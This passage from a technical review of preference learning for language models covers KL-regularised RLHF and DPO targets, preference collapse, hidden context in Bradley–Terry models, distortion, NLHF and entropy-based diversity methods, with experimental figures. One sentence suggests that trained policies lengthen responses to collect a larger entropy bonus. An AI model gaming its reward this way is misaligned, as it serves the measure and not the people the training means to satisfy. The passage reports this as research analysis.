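At $\beta=1$, only the log link with a uniform reference gives 70:30, and it also matches the human proportions for every other pair. Forward KL gives 70:30 at $\beta=0.89$, but the same $\beta$ turns a 90:10 preference into 84:16.

Developers rarely use $\beta=1$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. Under reverse KL, these values raise people's odds to between the 10th and 100th power. Forward KL leaves B, the minority choice, with much more probability. At $\beta=0.1$, B gets over 250 times the probability it gets under reverse KL. At $\beta=0.01$, B still gets 0.6% under forward KL, compared with about $10^{-37}$ under reverse KL.

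The pattern is similar with more options. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which four answers get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. With a uniform reference and $\beta=0.1$, the reverse-KL target gives the leading answer 99.996%. Forward KL gives 94.3%, 2.4%, 1.9% and 1.4%, which keeps the smaller groups visible and in the right order, but far below their survey shares. At $\beta=1$, forward KL comes close to the survey with 57%, 17%, 14% and 12%, and the log link matches it exactly.

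### Bias from the reference and preference collapse

The last two rows of the 70:30 table show the effect of the reference policy. At $\beta=1$ under reverse KL, the target odds are the reference's odds multiplied by people's odds. A reference that favours A by 90:10 gives a target of 95:5. If the reference instead favours B by 90:10, the answer that 70% of people prefer appears only 21% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call this an algorithmic bias because it remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Stopping training early can reduce the bias but not remove it, because the target itself doesn't match people's preference proportions.

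In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference gives one of two responses almost no probability relative to the other, and the trained policy does the same regardless of which response people prefer. Such an imbalance is common between whole responses. When they sampled two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference's share for one of them was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect differences in length are the cause, but small differences in probability per token, compounded over a whole response, are enough to produce the imbalance.

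They also argue that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. The table supports this, although their formula, like the first version in the f-DPO paper, leaves out the constant $\lambda$. Their claim that collapse occurs under any f-divergence is too strong, because a forward-KL target can favour a response that the reference almost never produces. If 70% prefer response A and the reference gives it a probability of one in a million, its forward-KL target probability is 0.0007% at $\beta=1$ but 88% at $\beta=0.1$.

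But the reference can also correct for paraphrases, which Plackett–Luce counts as separate options. Suppose people prefer any statement of view A to any statement of view B by 70:30, but A has one phrasing and B has three. A's phrasing has weight 7 and B's have weight 3 each, so B gets 9/16, or 56%, of the probability. A reference that gives each view 50% in total, however it divides that among phrasings, restores 70:30 at $\beta=1$. The odds between two strings are therefore a poor guide to how a model divides probability between views.

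### The 2024 experiments

A plain entropy bonus failed on real text. As with SimPO's target, only the reward keeps nonsense strings improbable. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with this bonus, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. A perplexity of 2,344 is roughly equivalent to choosing among 2,344 equally likely tokens at each step. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15 with the bonus and 5.48 under standard RLHF.

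Their practical version applies the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. They proved that the resulting policy matches preferences among the responses above the threshold. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Whole responses almost never have probabilities that high, so these thresholds make sense only for single tokens, which the proof about whole responses doesn't directly cover.

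To measure the result, they took two responses to each test prompt and computed the KL divergence from the policy's odds between them to the reward model's odds. They call the average the preference matching divergence. The table gives the best threshold in each setting, with standard RLHF first in each cell:

| Model | $\beta$ | Matching divergence | Entropy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
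| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 → 1.57 | 1.05 → 0.79 | 108 → 254 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 → 1.33 | 0.92 → 0.90 | 131 → 256 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 → 0.89 | 1.84 → 1.57 | 89 → 241 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 → 0.68 | 1.85 → 1.71 | 110 → 229 |

The paper's headline improvements are 29% for Llama at $\beta=1$ and 41% for OPT at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.1$, the improvement for Llama is 13%. The remaining divergences are also large. A policy that put all its probability on one response in every pair would have a divergence of 1.57 if the reward model gave that response a 21% chance of winning, and 0.69 if it gave both responses an equal chance.

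The matched models had lower entropy than the standard ones, although the method was meant to make them more diverse. Their answers were also about twice as long. Çağatan and Akgün point out that a policy can get a larger entropy bonus by writing longer responses, which may explain the length. Because the measure compares the policy with a reward model, it doesn't show whether either matches human preferences.

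### What Bradley–Terry hides when people disagree

A 70:30 split in favor of A over B can mean that 30% of people firmly prefer B, or that everyone slightly prefers A and often chooses carelessly. A Bradley–Terry model fits both cases identically. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the data, including who the labeler is, which instructions they followed and how attentive they were.

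If every pair of responses is equally common in the data and the data is unlimited, the fitted rewards provably rank responses by average win rate. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. This ranking is why the balanced answer on the car ban comes first.

Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer a response. In one example, students use a chatbot for advice on college admissions, and most are too well off to need Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of them lose 0.1 units of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 5. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 0.92, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving them out. Trained on these comparisons with $\beta=0.1$ and a uniform reference, the chatbot would leave the grants out 99.9999% of the time.

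Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons can't always reveal which response has the higher average utility. The fitted ranking does order responses by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response's utility.

Choice shares also can't be recovered from pairwise win rates in general. The win rates in the car-ban example would be the same if 10% of people ranked the responses A, B, C, 35% B, A, C, 20% B, C, A and 35% C, A, B, but 55% would then choose B first instead of 20%. Pairwise data still limit the possible shares. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it in every pair, so its choice share can't exceed its lowest win rate. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses pairwise data to infer which population shares are possible and aligns the policy with them. An adjustable setting trades proportionality against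 picking the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other by a majority.

#### Average satisfaction

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines whether training satisfies users on average, rather than whether it reproduces preference proportions. Each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(s(u_1-u_2))$, where $s$ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. The paper writes $s$ as $\beta$, which here does not mean the strength of a penalty. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers.

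If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

At $s=5$, where a user picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, this is 2.5, so some population would get no more than about 40% of the satisfaction it could have had.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves roughly this bound. It treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about $s$ even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in $s$, and it is unbounded if the two responses in each comparison are correlated samples. These are worst cases, so typical distortion may be much smaller.

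NLHF does not reproduce human preference proportions. If one response beats every other in pairwise comparisons (a Condorcet winner), the NLHF solution without a reference penalty always gives that response, so 70:30 and 51:49 preferences both become 100:0. It mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a different payoff could make the game's solution match human preferences. It proves that no payoff that is a smooth, learnable function of the pairwise preferences guarantees a unique solution matching a target policy, even if Bradley–Terry holds. The method with the best guarantee on average satisfaction therefore can't be adapted to match preferences just by changing its payoff.

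#### Modelling the groups

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes several other methods that try to identify the groups in the data. EM-DPO learns how common each type of preference is and a policy for each type. MinMax-DPO then picks the policy whose worst-off group has the least regret. GDPO predicts how beliefs are distributed, then generates a response that fits a given belief. Of these, GDPO comes closest to reproducing the spread of views, because its proportions apply to beliefs rather than individual strings.

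Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's preference data, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method revealed the conflict between the two criteria without labels for it. Scoring responses by the low end of their reward distribution also meant that harmful answers to jailbreak prompts got the higher score less often. In one version, this happened 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model.

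### Evidence on diversity since 2025

Slocum and colleagues aim at proportional representation by giving entropy its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), has the same objective as H-DPO, which Omura and colleagues developed mainly to sharpen models. With $h$ again the entropy weight relative to $\beta$, the target is the DPO target raised to the power $1/h$. When $h\beta=1$, it becomes

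$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta}\,e^{r(y)},$$

so people's odds enter at their true size and the reference counts for little. For a 70:30 preference, a 90:10 reference and $\beta=0.1$, the result is 74:26.

For full text, flattening the reference this much brings back the problem of nonsense. If each token in a 100-token string has a reference probability of one in ten million, the string has a probability of $10^{-700}$. At $\beta=0.1$ its weight becomes $10^{-70}$, and there are up to $10^{500}$ such strings. Slocum and colleagues nevertheless report that SPL never produced mostly nonsense, even at $h=11$, so their trained models must have remained far from this target distribution. Quality declined at high $h$, and the best results came from values between ordinary DPO ($h=1$) and full proportional representation ($h=10$ at their $\beta$).

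In experiments that trained Mistral 7B Instruct on Anthropic's data, SPL had a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO sampled at higher temperatures. This held for all nine combinations of three diversity measures and three quality measures. SPL also beat DPO with more careful sampling rules, such as discarding unlikely tokens, on six of the nine.

In an experiment on political opinions, each model wrote 32 responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o-mini rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Ratings varied more with SPL at $h=2$ than with ordinary DPO. DPO at temperature 1.4 produced a similar spread, but many of its answers broke down into fragments of code and random words. GPT-4o-mini rated one such answer "strongly agree", so some of the measured spread may be noise.

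A wider spread of opinions may not be more accurate. The experiment didn't compare the ratings with a survey of any population, so SPL's opinions could vary in proportions that match no population's. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant view. A similar study comparing SPL or forward-KL regularization with the answers of a defined group of people would give much better evidence of whether the policy reproduces human proportions than entropy or the spread of ratings does.

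The ideal in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is instead for all satisfactory answers to be equally likely, much as in MARA, so a 70:30 preference between two acceptable answers should become 50:50. The paper's method, QEMPO, maximizes entropy while keeping the average reward at least as high as RLHF's. Its target is proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, which equals the preference-matching target when $\lambda=1$.

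Pan and colleagues, however, set $\lambda$ to 250 in their DPO-style experiments. If the rewards were Bradley–Terry rewards, the target would turn odds of 7 to 3 into $10^{92}$ to 1. QEMPO still produced more varied answers than RLHF on all four models, which is another sign that trained models can be far from their targets. SPL, which they also tested, usually increased diversity, but on Llama 3.1 8B it had the lowest diversity of all the methods, and on two of the four models its answers were worse than those of the untrained model.

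### Whether matching is desirable

Matching preference proportions is most useful when someone wants to know the proportions themselves. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. A 90:10 split and a 55:45 split call for different menus, but a model that always names the favourite gives the same answer for both. Slocum and colleagues worry about the effect on public debate. If millions of people ask a model about inequality and nearly all get the majority's answer, the model may reinforce that view at the expense of the others.

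Matching also preserves harmless variety. People have almost no preference between many synonyms, and a policy that almost always picks the word people prefer 52:48 will use the same words everywhere. Slocum and colleagues cite Kobak and colleagues, who found that some words ChatGPT favours became far more common in academic papers after its release.

The main argument against matching is that it reproduces raters' mistakes just as it reproduces their opinions. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37% of the time in Anthropic's data, and say that much of this is probably random error. If all of it were error, and every rater really preferred the same response, each rater would be choosing wrongly about 25% of the time. A matching policy would then give the worse response about a quarter of the time. A small $\beta$ is an advantage here because it amplifies the majority preference,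 and independent errors cancel out as they do in a vote.

Mathematics shows the cost. Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model with $\beta=0.1$ and let it try each GSM8K problem up to 128 times. SPL here uses $h=1.1$, an entropy weight of only 0.11, so it is still far from proportional representation:

| GSM8K problems | One attempt: DPO | SPL | 128 attempts: DPO | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
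| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Making the policy slightly flatter lowered the score by ten points on easy problems with one attempt and raised it by ten points on hard problems with 128 attempts. The extra variety helps only if the model can make many attempts and there is a way to check the answers.

On factual questions, it is better for a policy to match the chance that an answer is right than the share of people who believe it. Slocum and colleagues found that raising $h$ brought models' confidence closer to their accuracy on two multiple-choice tests without making them less accurate. One of the tests, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people get wrong, so a model that copied the public's answers would do badly on it.

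Safety is a harder case because labelers may really disagree. If 75% of them prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer and 25% prefer the dangerous answer, a matching policy gives the dangerous answer one time in four. Xiao and colleagues avoid such problems by requiring a match only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion, but deciding which prompts those are is often controversial.

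Even for pure matters of preference, a policy can match the population without serving each person in it. A chatbot that matched the 80:20 preference about Pell Grants would mention them in one conversation out of five, chosen at random. Most low-income students would not hear about them, and most of the students who did would not need them. A chatbot that first asked about family income could mention the grants to the students who would benefit, but its answers would then depend on the user rather than on the population's proportions.
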